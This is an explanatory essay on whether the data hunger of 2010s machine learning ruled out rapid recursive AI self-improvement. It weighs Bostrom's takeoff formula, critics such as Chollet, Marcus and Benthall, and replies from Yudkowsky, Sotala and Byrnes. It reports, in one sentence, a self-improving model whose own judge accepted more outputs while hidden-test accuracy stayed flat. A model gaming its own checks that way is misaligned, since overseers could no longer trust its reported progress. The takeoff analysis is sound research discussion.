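# Did sample-inefficient learning ever rule out rapid AI self-improvement?

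## What sample efficiency and recursive self-improvement mean

Sample efficiency measures how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI in a way that makes the improved system better at making the next improvement. In the 2010s, some researchers argued that an AI system could not make itself much more capable in a short time, because the machine learning of the day needed thousands or millions of examples for skills that people pick up from a few. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on what counts as an example, what counts as self-improvement, and how short the time has to be.

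### How a model learns

The systems in question are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, compare to knobs that set how inputs turn into outputs. In their account of training, the network takes in an image and outputs a score for each category the image might belong to. At first the scores are useless. A formula, usually called the loss, measures how far they are from the correct scores, and the training program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss. It adjusts all the weights at once, then repeats the process with more images. If a photo shows a leopard and the network gives "cheetah" 0.5 and "leopard" 0.2, one round of training might raise the leopard score to 0.21. Training takes so long partly because the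 steps are this small.

Supervised learning means training a model on labelled examples. Each example pairs an input with the right answer, which a person has usually supplied. For instance, an example might pair a photo of a dog with the word "beagle".

In pretraining, a model learns to predict raw text or other data before anyone trains it for a particular task. Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Given "The capital of France is", the model should put a high probability on "Paris". The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Because the right answer is always the next token in the document, nobody has to label the text, so pretraining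 can use a large share of the public internet.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. For example, a chess program might get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, without being told which moves were right. A single score at the end of a forty-move game gives very little information about any one move, so such programs tend to need a great many games.

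The phrase "millions of labelled examples" recurs in arguments from the 2010s. A concrete example is ImageNet, the collection of photographs that researchers used to compare image classifiers. The version used in its annual contest had about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories, or roughly 1,200 per category, and the categories included over a hundred dog breeds. Workers on an online marketplace had checked the labels by hand. AlexNet, the network that won in 2012 and set off the deep-learning boom, was trained on the whole set about ninety times. ImageNet was not especially large. LeCun and colleagues estimated that a typical deep-learning system might have hundreds of millions of weights and hundreds of millions of labelled examples to train them on.

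### Counting examples

A learner's sample efficiency is measured by how many examples it needs to reach a given level of skill. A comparison between two learners has to state that level, because the gap between them can change a lot with it. *HuMam* (2025) compares two controllers for humanoid robots, both trained by reinforcement learning. To reach a score of 240, the new controller needed 15.8 million samples, 13% fewer than the older one's 18.2 million. To reach 260, it needed 20.2 million, about 42% fewer than the older one's 35.0 million.

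The number of examples a learner needs also depends on what it already knows. *DexRoam* (2026), a project on teaching two-handed robots household-style manipulation, varied the number of training demonstrations on the robot itself, with and without 50 recordings per task of people doing the same job. On all three tasks, 25 robot demonstrations with the human recordings did as well as or better than 50 without them. It is defensible to say the robot needed either 25 examples or 75, and neither count includes the data used to train the underlying robot model before the experiment. With the human recordings but no robot demonstrations, the success rate was zero.

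The same ambiguity affects every comparison between machines and people, since an adult who learns a card game from one explanation has had decades of practice with language, rules and other games. For this reason, François Chollet, the computer scientist behind the ARC reasoning tests, included prior knowledge in his definition of intelligence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, summarizes Chollet's measure as how efficiently a system acquires skills, relative to what it started with, how much experience it had and how hard the generalization was.

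Sample efficiency also depends on what counts as a sample. Suppose a language model pretrained on a trillion tokens learns to sort customer complaints from twenty labelled ones. It needed only twenty examples if we count labels, but just over a trillion tokens if we count all the data it trained on. The first count matters for the cost of labelling, and the second matters if the world is running out of text.

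In reinforcement learning, a sample is one interaction with an environment, such as a move in a game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how simple methods use each sample once and discard it. Other methods use their samples to build a model of the environment, which reduces the number of real trials needed as long as the model's predictions are good. These methods may well need more computing, however. For this reason *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of ways to train AI agents, counts training examples, interactions and computing separately, and treats comparisons as meaningful only where data and computing are reported together. The survey compares two methods of training AI to use a search engine, s3 and Search-R1. s3 reached about the same accuracy as Search-R1 with roughly 70 times fewer training examples, which the survey attributes to the trained part of s3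 having a narrower skill to learn. Dividing a task differently can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed, even if the learner is no better.

Sample efficiency measures how many samples a learner needs, not how long they take to collect. A million games of chess at one second each, spread over a thousand computers, take about seventeen minutes. A million harvests, spread over a thousand fields, would take a thousand growing seasons.

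### The intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might improve machines is older than any of these methods. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once someone has built a good enough machine, people can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will then occur. The version usually quoted is from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

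Good's argument begins with a machine that already outperforms people at every intellectual activity, presumably including learning. It leaves open how many examples anyone would need to build that machine and how long each round of design would take. It also doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code, though popular accounts often describe one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good as describing a feedback process in technological development, which could equally take place across a research operation made up of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centers.

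The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a formula in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement or, in Thorstad's more exact wording, how much optimization power it takes to produce one more unit of intelligence at the current margin. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) writes this relationship as dI/dt = O/R, where the growth rate of intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. The equation makes it easy to see how different assumptions affect that rate.

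If a fixed team of human engineers supplies all the effort and recalcitrance stays constant, then O/R is a constant and intelligence rises in a straight line. Now let the system supply the effort, in proportion to its own intelligence, so that O = αI. Then dI/dt = (α/R)I, and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69R/α. If recalcitrance also falls as the system gets smarter, growth is faster than exponential and the curve can shoot up to infinity at a definite date. In an illustrative model of Bostrom's that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and is infinite at 18. (Benthall also works out what happens if recalcitrance rises instead.)

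Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system's own work becomes the main cause of its further improvement. Before that point, progress depends mostly on what people contribute.

Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities in this formula, as Benthall points out, and *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group commentary on the chapter, describes the equation as true by definition. The formula cannot show that an explosion will happen, but it can show that an obstacle would have to raise recalcitrance or limit optimization power. A need for large amounts of data could do either. If every gain in ability required a large new collection of examples, recalcitrance would be high. If a system could not learn to do research at all, because examples of good research are scarce, its own contribution to optimization power would stay near zero and crossover would never come.

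### Getting better, improving itself, speeding up

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 recent papers and found that writers use "self-improvement" for everything from a chatbot correcting its own draft to programs that conduct AI research. Nearly all the work measured a system's improvement against a fixed outside standard.

We can distinguish three kinds of improvement, of which only the last is recursive. First, a system can get better because people improve it, as when engineers retrain a spam filter on last month's mail and it catches more spam. Second, a system can improve itself, as when a language model writes practice problems, attempts them, and trains on the attempts that pass a check. The model gets better at such problems, but its designers gave it the training procedure, and it may be no better than before at inventing such procedures.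 Third, improvement can speed up further improvement, because each new version is better at producing the next. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, made the same distinction in the 2000s, when he defined recursive self-improvement as growth in a system's capacity to improve, as well as in its performance on tasks.

A rising score is not enough to tell these apart. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a "swap test" that could. It gives the earlier and later versions of the improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compares the successors they produce. Showing that gains compound would require repeating the test and finding that the advantage grows. Of the 26 studies in their sample that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but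 only 4 compared earlier and later versions from identical starting points at a matched budget. Even the simpler claim that a system got better can turn out to be false. In one case they cite, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy on a hidden test stayed flat. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) similarly grades robot learning on a scale that runs from adjusting to the task at hand, through lasting gains in skill and inherited changes to the learning process, up to a verified gain in the improver.

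Real recursion can also be too weak to matter. *Superintelligence 6* gives the hypothetical example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's own staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, so they would save 0.05% of their time and build the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. At that rate, it would take about 1,400 such improvements to double the pace of work. Whether self-improvement is rapid therefore depends on how strong the feedback is, and showing that some feedback exists does not settle the question.

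### How fast is rapid

Writers in the 2010s often imagined very rapid self-improvement. Bostrom classified takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or centuries). He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay looking back on the debates of that period, gives the typical timescale as "days, weeks, maybe months", with a small team and very little computing power.

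Growth can accelerate and still be slow. In Thorstad's example of exponential growth at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years.

From here on, rapid self-improvement means that AI systems doing AI research make several years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in a year or less. This is the pace of a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's scheme. It requires much less than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks, in which growth keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The choice of threshold matters to the argument from sample inefficiency. If an AI system had to wait three months for fresh data before each major advance, a takeoff in days would be impossible, but a year would still allow four advances, which could add up to several years of ordinary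 progress if each were large enough.

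## The 2010s case that data-hungry learning prevents rapid self-improvement

None of the 2010s critics discussed below gave a complete argument that needing large amounts of data prevents rapid self-improvement. The following version is a reconstruction that combines parts from different people and adds the steps they left out.

- Premise 1: A learning system needs far more examples than a person to acquire a skill.
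- Premise 2: Little carries over, so each new skill needs its own large set of examples.
- Premise 3: The examples must come from people or from contact with the world, at the pace these allow.
- Premise 4: A data-hungry system cannot acquire the skills that improving AI requires, because examples of good research are few.
- Premise 5: Such a system cannot soon cure its own data hunger.
- Conclusion: AI systems that learn in this way cannot improve themselves rapidly.

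By 2018 there was good evidence for Premise 1 and mixed evidence for Premise 2. Premise 3 was true of most training data, although game-playing programs were already an exception. Premises 4 and 5 were predictions that nobody had tested directly.

### How the premises fit together

Suppose an AI system has to learn ten research skills, one after another, before it can build a better version of itself. Each skill takes 100,000 examples, and human experts can write 1,000 examples a day. Each skill therefore takes 100 days, and all ten take 1,000 days, almost three years. A faster computer would hardly help, because the system spends nearly all this time waiting for the experts.

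The delay depends on Premises 2 and 3 as much as on Premise 1. If some of the learning carried over, so that each skill needed only half as many examples as the one before, all ten skills would take about 200 days. If a program could generate good examples at 1,000 a second, all ten would take about 17 minutes, even though the system would still need 100,000 examples per skill.

Premise 4 limits what the system itself can contribute to the research. A graduate student might become a competent researcher after reading a few hundred papers and working on a few projects. A machine that needed 10,000 times as much material would need several million good papers, and its field might not contain that many. If it didn't, spending more time or money on collecting papers wouldn't help.

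The argument needs Premise 5 because sample efficiency depends on the learning method, which is software. Without that premise, a system that could do any AI research at all might begin by making itself less data-hungry. Even if Premise 5 is true, human researchers might find a more sample-efficient method first, and the argument wouldn't apply to the systems they then built. At best, it shows that rapid self-improvement can't happen until there is a better way of learning.

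### Many examples, and little carried over

In a 2016 critique, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence faulted Bostrom for saying almost nothing about data. Lawrence argued that deep networks needed far more data than any person uses for a similar task, and that they had done poorly with the amounts available in the 1990s but succeeded once there was enough. He concluded that society could steer AI by changing the rules on personal data, which is a point about governance rather than speed. He doubted runaway intelligence for a separate reason. Errors build up as a forecaster looks further ahead, so he argued that extra intelligence stops helping beyond some point, though he tended to agree with Bostrom that this point lay well above the human level.

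In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) listed ten problems with the technique, starting with its need for large amounts of data. As one example, he invented the word "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears this definition can immediately work out whether they have one. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition, and worked best with "thousands, millions or even billions of training examples". He also cited his 1999 experiment, in which seven-month-old babies learned an abstract, language-like rule from two minutes of unlabelled examples.

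The schmister example is a slightly unfair comparison, because the person starts with far more relevant knowledge than the machine. The babies' learning is harder to explain by prior knowledge, because they had heard only seven months of speech, which is very little by the standards of machine learning.

Some researchers thought the problem would get worse as tasks got harder. Marcus quotes a 2017 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues on the networks then used for images. Engineers had designed these networks to recognize an object anywhere in a picture, but not from an unfamiliar angle. These networks might need exponentially more labelled images to cover every kind of change in viewpoint. If covering one kind of change took ten versions of each photo, covering three kinds in combination could take a thousand.

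Chollet made a similar case in *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the Keras blog. To land a rocket on the moon, he wrote, a deep network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, because it could only handle situations very close to ones in its training data. People can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts. Chollet called the network's ability "local generalization" and the human one "extreme generalization". Another of his examples, which bears on Premise 2, was a network that controlled a human body. It would have to get the body killed many thousands of times before it learned to avoid cars, and in a new city it would have to relearn most of what it knew.

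Besides these thought experiments, Marcus cited test results. The AI company DeepMind had trained networks to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Researchers at another company, Vicarious, found that a more efficient successor to DeepMind's system failed when they changed the game slightly, by altering the height of the paddle or putting a wall in the middle of the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang ran a comparable test on 16 models that answered questions about a passage of text. When they added a distracting sentence to the passage, such as one about an invented quarterback in a different football game, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

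Both tests showed that the models had learned something narrower than their original scores suggested. But neither test measured how many examples a model needs to learn its next skill, which is what Premise 2 is about. A network that fails when the paddle is repositioned might need a hundred more games to recover, or ten million.

Some learning did carry over, however, at least between similar tasks. Chollet described some of the evidence in *The future of deep learning*, a companion post on the Keras blog from the same month. Engineers commonly took a network already trained to pick out visual features and reused its weights for a new task. Training on several loosely related tasks at once also tended to improve performance on each. For example, a translation model trained on both English to German and French to Italian did better at each pair.

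### Examples at the pace of the world

*Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) comes closest to arguing that data-hungry learning prevents rapid self-improvement. It is the text of a talk by Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who did not share the worries in Bostrom's book of the same title. Cegłowski gave eleven arguments against the substance of Bostrom's scenario. Several are jokes, and two concern learning.

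The first of these was that AI was succeeding by "pouring absolutely massive amounts of data into relatively simple neural networks". A trained network was also hard to understand, and Cegłowski saw no way to keep improving it except by retraining it on more data. The other argument was that people need years of contact with the world before they become intelligent. An AI might need less, but Cegłowski thought it unclear how much less. Events in the real world take seconds or longer to observe, and the first AI would have only people to learn from. More intelligent animals have longer childhoods, so he suggested that people might have to look after an AI for decades.

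The Idle Words talk also contains a story that illustrates Premise 3, although Cegłowski told it to make fun of the intelligence explosion. A team builds a robot that tells jokes and goes home for the weekend. The robot rewrites itself repeatedly, and by Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human. Alone in the building, the robot could have made its code faster or studied every joke ever written, but it had no way to find out whether anyone would laugh at a new one. If it needed reactions from a million people to improve, it would have had to find that many listeners.

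A program can learn some subjects without human feedback. A chess program can tell from the rules who has won, and MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) points out that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go that year after three days of playing against itself. Even in image recognition, people didn't supply every example by hand. Marcus mentions that AlexNet also trained on shifted, mirrored, brighter and darker copies of each labelled photo. A program made these copies with very little computation, although each one still depended on a photo that a person had labelled.

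The childhood argument is also in tension with Premise 1. According to Premise 1, people learn quickly from only a few examples, while Cegłowski argued that they learn slowly, over years of experience. Both can be true, because adults learn quickly by drawing on what they learned slowly as children. But in that case, a machine might also learn new skills quickly after one slow childhood, and if it did, Premise 2 would be false of it.

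Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later turned to brain research, likewise held that learning takes time. In his view, intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, and a faster processor can't supply the experience this requires. But he wanted to build intelligent machines by copying the way the human neocortex (the brain's outer layer) learns. He didn't expect deep learning to produce them. His objection supports Premise 3 without relying on Premise 1, since it would apply even to a machine that learned as efficiently as a person.

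### Learning to do research

Chollet held a stronger version of Premise 4. In *The limitations of deep learning*, he wrote that programming and the scientific method were out of reach for deep learning, "no matter how much data you throw at them". He thought that even a network trained on millions of descriptions of software products, along with the code engineers had written for each, couldn't read a new description and write the code.

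Chollet's argument was mostly about what deep networks can learn, and had little to do with a scarcity of examples. A deep network is a chain of smooth mathematical transformations, so a small change to the input shifts the output gradually. Most computer programs don't behave like this, and Chollet noted that it was very hard to train a network even to sort a list. If he was right, a network would fail at research however many good examples it had. Premise 4 is more modest, because it allows that a system could learn to do research from enough examples. Chollet was also predicting what deep networks would be able to do, and language models now routinely write working software from descriptions.

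There was already some reason to doubt even the modest version. Chollet explained in *The future of deep learning* that machine-learning engineers spent much of their time choosing settings, such as how many layers a network should have and how large each should be. A program could do this job by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the lowest loss, without any examples of good research. Such tools were in common use by 2017, and Chollet had built one years earlier to win machine-learning competitions. Preparing the data was harder to automate, since it took knowledge of the subject and a clear idea of what the engineer wanted. But a program that can measure whether a change helped can search for good changes, so scarce examples are an obstacle mainly where a system has to learn research by imitation.

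Chollet also expected someone to find the cure for data-hungry learning that, under Premise 5, the system cannot find itself. He predicted that future systems would combine neural networks with ordinary programming tools, such as loops and logical rules, and save useful routines in a shared library. Such a system could use the library to assemble a model for a new task from very little data, much as people learn a new video game quickly because they have played others. Chollet thought these systems could grow with little or no human involvement and might amount to artificial general intelligence. In the same post, he called the idea that a robot apocalypse would follow "a pure fantasy".

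So one of the clearest critics of data-hungry learning thought the problem was temporary, and rejected the intelligence explosion anyway. Marcus also wanted to fix the problem, by supplementing deep learning with other techniques. He noted that Vicarious had already built a system that could handle some of the altered versions of Breakout, though it apparently couldn't learn many different games, as DeepMind's system could. The people who documented data hunger were often trying to get rid of it, though none of this shows that a solution was close in 2018.

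### Four ways to predict better

Benthall argued more directly against the intelligence explosion. He proposed that becoming more intelligent in any area, including improving one's own intelligence, partly means getting better at predicting what happens in that area. If an agent can't improve its predictions much by changing itself, it can't cause an explosion that way either.

His imaginary agent predicts by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

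P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis H before the agent saw the data D. P(D|H) is the probability of the data if H is true, and P(D) is the overall probability of the data. P(H|D) is the revised probability of H.

Suppose 1% of people have an illness. A test gives a positive result for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. Among 10,000 people, 100 are ill and 90 of them test positive, while 891 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has a 90 in 981 chance of being ill, or about 9.2%.

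Benthall identified four ways an agent could do better. The first is accuracy. Many real systems only approximate Bayes' rule, so an agent could improve its arithmetic, but it can't do better than the exact answer of 9.2%. It could also find faster ways to calculate, until it reaches the limit of its hardware. In both cases, recalcitrance becomes infinite at the limit.

The prior, the 1% that the calculation started from, is by definition what the agent believed before it learned anything from data. A more realistic prior gives better predictions, but the agent has no intelligent way to choose one without using data, so Benthall gave the prior infinite recalcitrance from the start.

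The remaining way to improve predictions is to get more data. In the example, a second positive result from an independent test of the same quality would raise the probability of illness to about 50%, and a third would raise it to about 91%. Further thought about the first result could not do this. But an agent has to interact with the world to get more data, and more isn't always better, since a biased sample can make its predictions worse. Benthall set no upper limit on the gains from data and listed the recalcitrance of data as "unknown", because it depends on the agent's surroundings. To predict better, an agent would therefore mainly need faster hardware and better data.

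This analysis gives some support to Premise 3 but doesn't involve Premise 1. An agent that follows Bayes' rule exactly already gets everything it can from its data, given its prior, so it isn't data-hungry. Real networks were far from this ideal, and critics objected that a system could improve enormously before it reached any of the limits. The "unknown" also matters, because if good data turned out to be cheap and fast to collect, the largest source of improvement would have low recalcitrance.

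### When each gain is harder than the last

Benthall also showed what happens to Bostrom's equation if recalcitrance rises with intelligence, a possibility that he said Bostrom hadn't mentioned. Recalcitrance might rise because a system makes the easiest discoveries first and then has to search longer for each new one. The cost of finding better data or hardware might rise in the same way. If both optimization power and recalcitrance increase in a straight line with intelligence, the equation becomes:

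dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

The numerator, optimization power, combines the system's own contribution, aI, with a fixed amount of outside help, b, such as the work of human researchers. The denominator is recalcitrance. When I is very large, b and d hardly matter and the growth rate settles near a/c, so intelligence rises linearly instead of exponentially.

Suppose that intelligence, I, starts at 1 and optimization power is I + 1. If recalcitrance is always 2, then dI/dt = (I + 1)/2, and intelligence grows exponentially, with I = 2e^(t/2) − 1. If recalcitrance is I + 1, then dI/dt = (I + 1)/(I + 1) = 1, and intelligence grows linearly, with I = 1 + t. The initial growth rate is 1 in both cases. The table adds an intermediate case, in which recalcitrance also starts at 2 but rises with the square root of I + 1.

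| Time | Constant recalcitrance | Square-root rise | Straight-line rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 23 | 9.1 | 6 |
| 10 | 296 | 23.5 | 11 |

The three cases might be hard to tell apart after two units of time, but after ten, intelligence has reached about 296 in one case and 11 in another.

A need for data could produce the right-hand column. Suppose a system collects data faster as it becomes more intelligent, but the amount of data it needs for each further gain grows at the same rate. The two effects cancel out, and its improvement never speeds up.

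However, linear growth can still be fast. For example, dI/dt = (10I + 1)/(I + 10) has the form of Benthall's equation. The growth rate is again 1 at the start, but it climbs towards 10. After about three units of time, intelligence has reached 10 and is growing five times as fast as at the start. If the unit is a year, this counts as rapid self-improvement, although there is no explosion. Recalcitrance therefore rules out rapid self-improvement only if it rises early and steeply enough, and the equation doesn't determine whether it does.

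Benthall twice wrote that the case against an explosion was not decisive, although the paper's subtitle describes it as a refutation of Bostrom. He presented the case as a reason to study recalcitrance more carefully and to worry about other things. Like Lawrence, he ended with policy, arguing that if data and hardware limit the growth of intelligence, the regulators of data storage and computing may matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms.

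### The environment as the bottleneck

Chollet had a broader reason to expect each gain to be harder than the last. He gave it in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", and repeated it in a later Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *François Chollet*. He argued that intelligence comes from the interaction of a brain, a body and an environment, so it makes little sense to imagine improving the brain alone. When one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. Chollet thought this was already true of very clever people, whose achievements depend less on their brains than on meeting the right problem at the right time.

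Chollet's main example was science, which improves itself because discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which make further discoveries easier. Yet in his view, its output has grown only linearly while its resources have grown exponentially. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he cited work by Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. Chollet described the graph as flat across physics, biology and medicine. He took this to mean that progress in a field gets exponentially harder, because the first researchers find the easy results. The ratings are subjective, though, and a flat graph could also reflect problems in how people organize and fund research.

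In this account, data would be only one of many possible bottlenecks. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would still have to wait for experiments, equipment, or other people. Chollet's argument therefore doesn't need any of the five premises, and evidence of data hunger adds little to it. He also didn't deny that AI could speed up research. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that recursive self-improvement was real, that any problem-solving process could go faster, and that something like an explosion was probably possible, to some extent, within a single specialized area.

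How much faster research could go depends on how severe the bottlenecks are, and Chollet did not estimate this for a machine. Yudkowsky criticized this omission, among other things, in the MIRI reply. He argued that a system may well need some experience of the world, but this doesn't mean it needs a lot, or that getting it takes "three decades instead of three days".

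## The case that data hunger was never a barrier

A system that needs a vast number of examples can still learn quickly if the examples arrive quickly, which is the simplest reason to doubt that data hunger ever ruled out rapid self-improvement. People who expected rapid self-improvement also argued that anyone can copy a trained model, that the human brain shows more efficient learning is possible, and that the limits Benthall described might lie far above human ability. These are all objections to the other premises, or to the step from the premises to the conclusion, rather than to Premise 1. They are much better at showing that rapid self-improvement is possible than that it is likely or near.

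### From examples to days

To convert a number of examples into a length of time, we divide:

Days needed = examples needed / examples supplied per day

A system that needs a million examples to learn to recognize a disease will take 100 days if it gets 10,000 a day, and one day if it gets a million a day. Its sample efficiency is the same in both cases. A doctor who needs only 100 cases but sees one a day will also take 100 days. The system that gets a million examples a day therefore needs 10,000 times as many examples as the doctor but learns 100 times as fast.

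The division only works if the examples can be collected at the same time. In trial-and-error learning, the results of one round often determine what to try in the next, so the process takes at least the number of rounds multiplied by the length of a round. Twenty rounds of a week-long experiment take twenty weeks, even if a thousand laboratories run each round together. If the experiment is a one-minute code test, twenty rounds take twenty minutes. So Premise 1 implies nothing about speed without something like Premise 3, which holds only for some subjects.

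### Learning from records

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) approached the same question through research on how people become experts. Learners need both practice and feedback that shows them when they were wrong. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction repeatedly, soon learn whether it was right, and become good at it. Intelligence analysts tend to perform badly even with long experience, as they face a different puzzle each time and may never learn the answer.

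But a learner can get feedback without live contact with the world. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. They guess the grandmaster's next move, then look it up. A person can study only one game at a time, whereas a machine could study a huge number in parallel. Sotala thought an AI could learn about social interaction similarly, by testing its predictions against videos, mailing lists and forums. It would need time to find and process the records, but it wouldn't have to wait for people to talk to it.

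A program can simulate chess perfectly, but its simulation of a conversation is only as good as its current understanding of people, so it needs outside data to find its mistakes. Sotala expected physics to require new experiments, but mathematics and software security to require little beyond the right reading material. He suggested that an AI might start with the subjects it could master fastest, such as programming and theoretical computer science, and use them to write better algorithms for itself.

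That would get around Premise 3 for some of the skills that matter most to self-improvement, but it is less convincing as a reply to Premise 4. A record of a grandmaster's game shows every move, while a published paper usually leaves out most of the failed experiments and why the researchers chose one idea over another. An AI that learned from papers would get plenty of feedback on what researchers found, but much less on how to decide what to try.

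### Train once, copy many times

Every new radiologist has to go through medical training, however many radiologists there already are. As Yudkowsky put it in the MIRI reply to Chollet, each new human has to start from scratch "instead of copying and pasting the knowledge". Copying a trained model's weights to another computer reproduces all its skills.

Suppose a person needs 1,000 examples to learn a job and a machine needs a million, but what the machine learns can be copied to other machines. Training one worker then takes a thousand times as many examples if the worker is a machine. For 1,000 workers, the total is a million examples either way. For 100,000 workers, the machines need only ten examples per worker, while people still need 1,000 each.

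The training examples are just as easy to copy. Collecting a million of them might take 100 days, but the system's next version can train on the same file as soon as its designers finish building it. They need new data only for skills, or levels of skill, that the old examples can't teach.

In Bostrom's terms, copies add optimization power. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, accepted that simulating even average humans would speed up scientific discovery if there were more of them and they ran faster. The size of the speedup is harder to estimate. Yudkowsky mentions a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people coordinating their moves online. He blames their loss on the slowness of human speech, which might not hold back a group of identical programs. Still, the game suggests that adding thousands of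 minds may help less than adding one better mind.

Copying also can't shorten the first round of training. If human experts need almost three years to write a system's training examples, making a million copies of the system won't speed them up. The argument from copying is therefore strongest once an AI can do useful research, and does little to rebut the claim that a data-hungry system will never reach that point.

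### The brain as proof of possibility

Inefficiency can also be a reason to expect large improvements. If a brain can learn from far fewer examples than a neural network, then such a physical system is possible, and engineers might build another. This assumes that people learn in a better way, and don't merely start with more relevant knowledge. The larger the gap, the more an AI system would gain by closing it, which makes Premise 5 crucial.

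Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes a strong version of this argument in *Foom & Doom 1*. He regards the cortex as more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units and starting from random connections. He thinks the algorithm must be reasonably simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which is fairly small. Humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to this brain design. Nobody knows how the algorithm works. Byrnes concludes that a powerful learning method remains to be found, and that large language models don't have it.

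He expects this method to need very little computing. He guesses that the graphics chip (GPU) in one gaming computer could train a human-level AI from scratch, using about a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. He explains part of his reasoning in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which estimates that the brain's 100 trillion connections hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of many gaming GPUs. These estimates cover how large a computer the method would need, not how many examples it would need.

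Byrnes also thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, which is at most a year's work for 30 researchers. On his account, this wouldn't require recursive self-improvement, because human researchers could do the work themselves.

The obvious objection is that someone would have found such a method by now if it existed. Byrnes replies that people sometimes overlook simple, valuable ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. Valuable discoveries can come late, as these examples show, but that doesn't establish that this one exists in the simple form he expects. As a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* complains, the argument soon becomes a dispute about "which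 prior you should apply".

In another comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, a reader accepts that a new method might arrive but questions how sudden its effects would be. The method would probably work first on an enormous cluster of computers and become more useful in several stages. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone would have used a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research. This would be less abrupt than what Byrnes describes, though it could still produce several years' worth of progress in one year.

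Sotala gives reasons to think that machines could eventually learn more efficiently than people. The size of the birth canal, the brain's need for energy and the slowness of neurons all limit human intelligence. It would be a coincidence if these limits fell exactly where extra intelligence stops helping a learner. An AI with enough computing power could also make up for scarce data by analyzing every experience as closely as a serious chess player analyzes a grandmaster's game. People can keep up that kind of analysis only for short periods. Sotala concludes only that rapid development "cannot be ruled out" and that its speed depends on how quickly better hardware and algorithms become available.

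### Two forecasts from one gap

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, by Yarrow Bouchard, draws a very different lesson from the same inefficiency. Bouchard puts human players' learning speed at more than 2,500 times that of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Human players could study AlphaStar's style, find its weaknesses and start winning. Bouchard defines general intelligence as this ability to learn fast. The usual case for near-term human-level AI relies on exponentially growing data and computing to make up for slow learning, and Bouchard thinks they can't. Bouchard infers that human-level AI is not close, because nobody seems to claim that learning efficiency is improving fast enough to close the gap soon.

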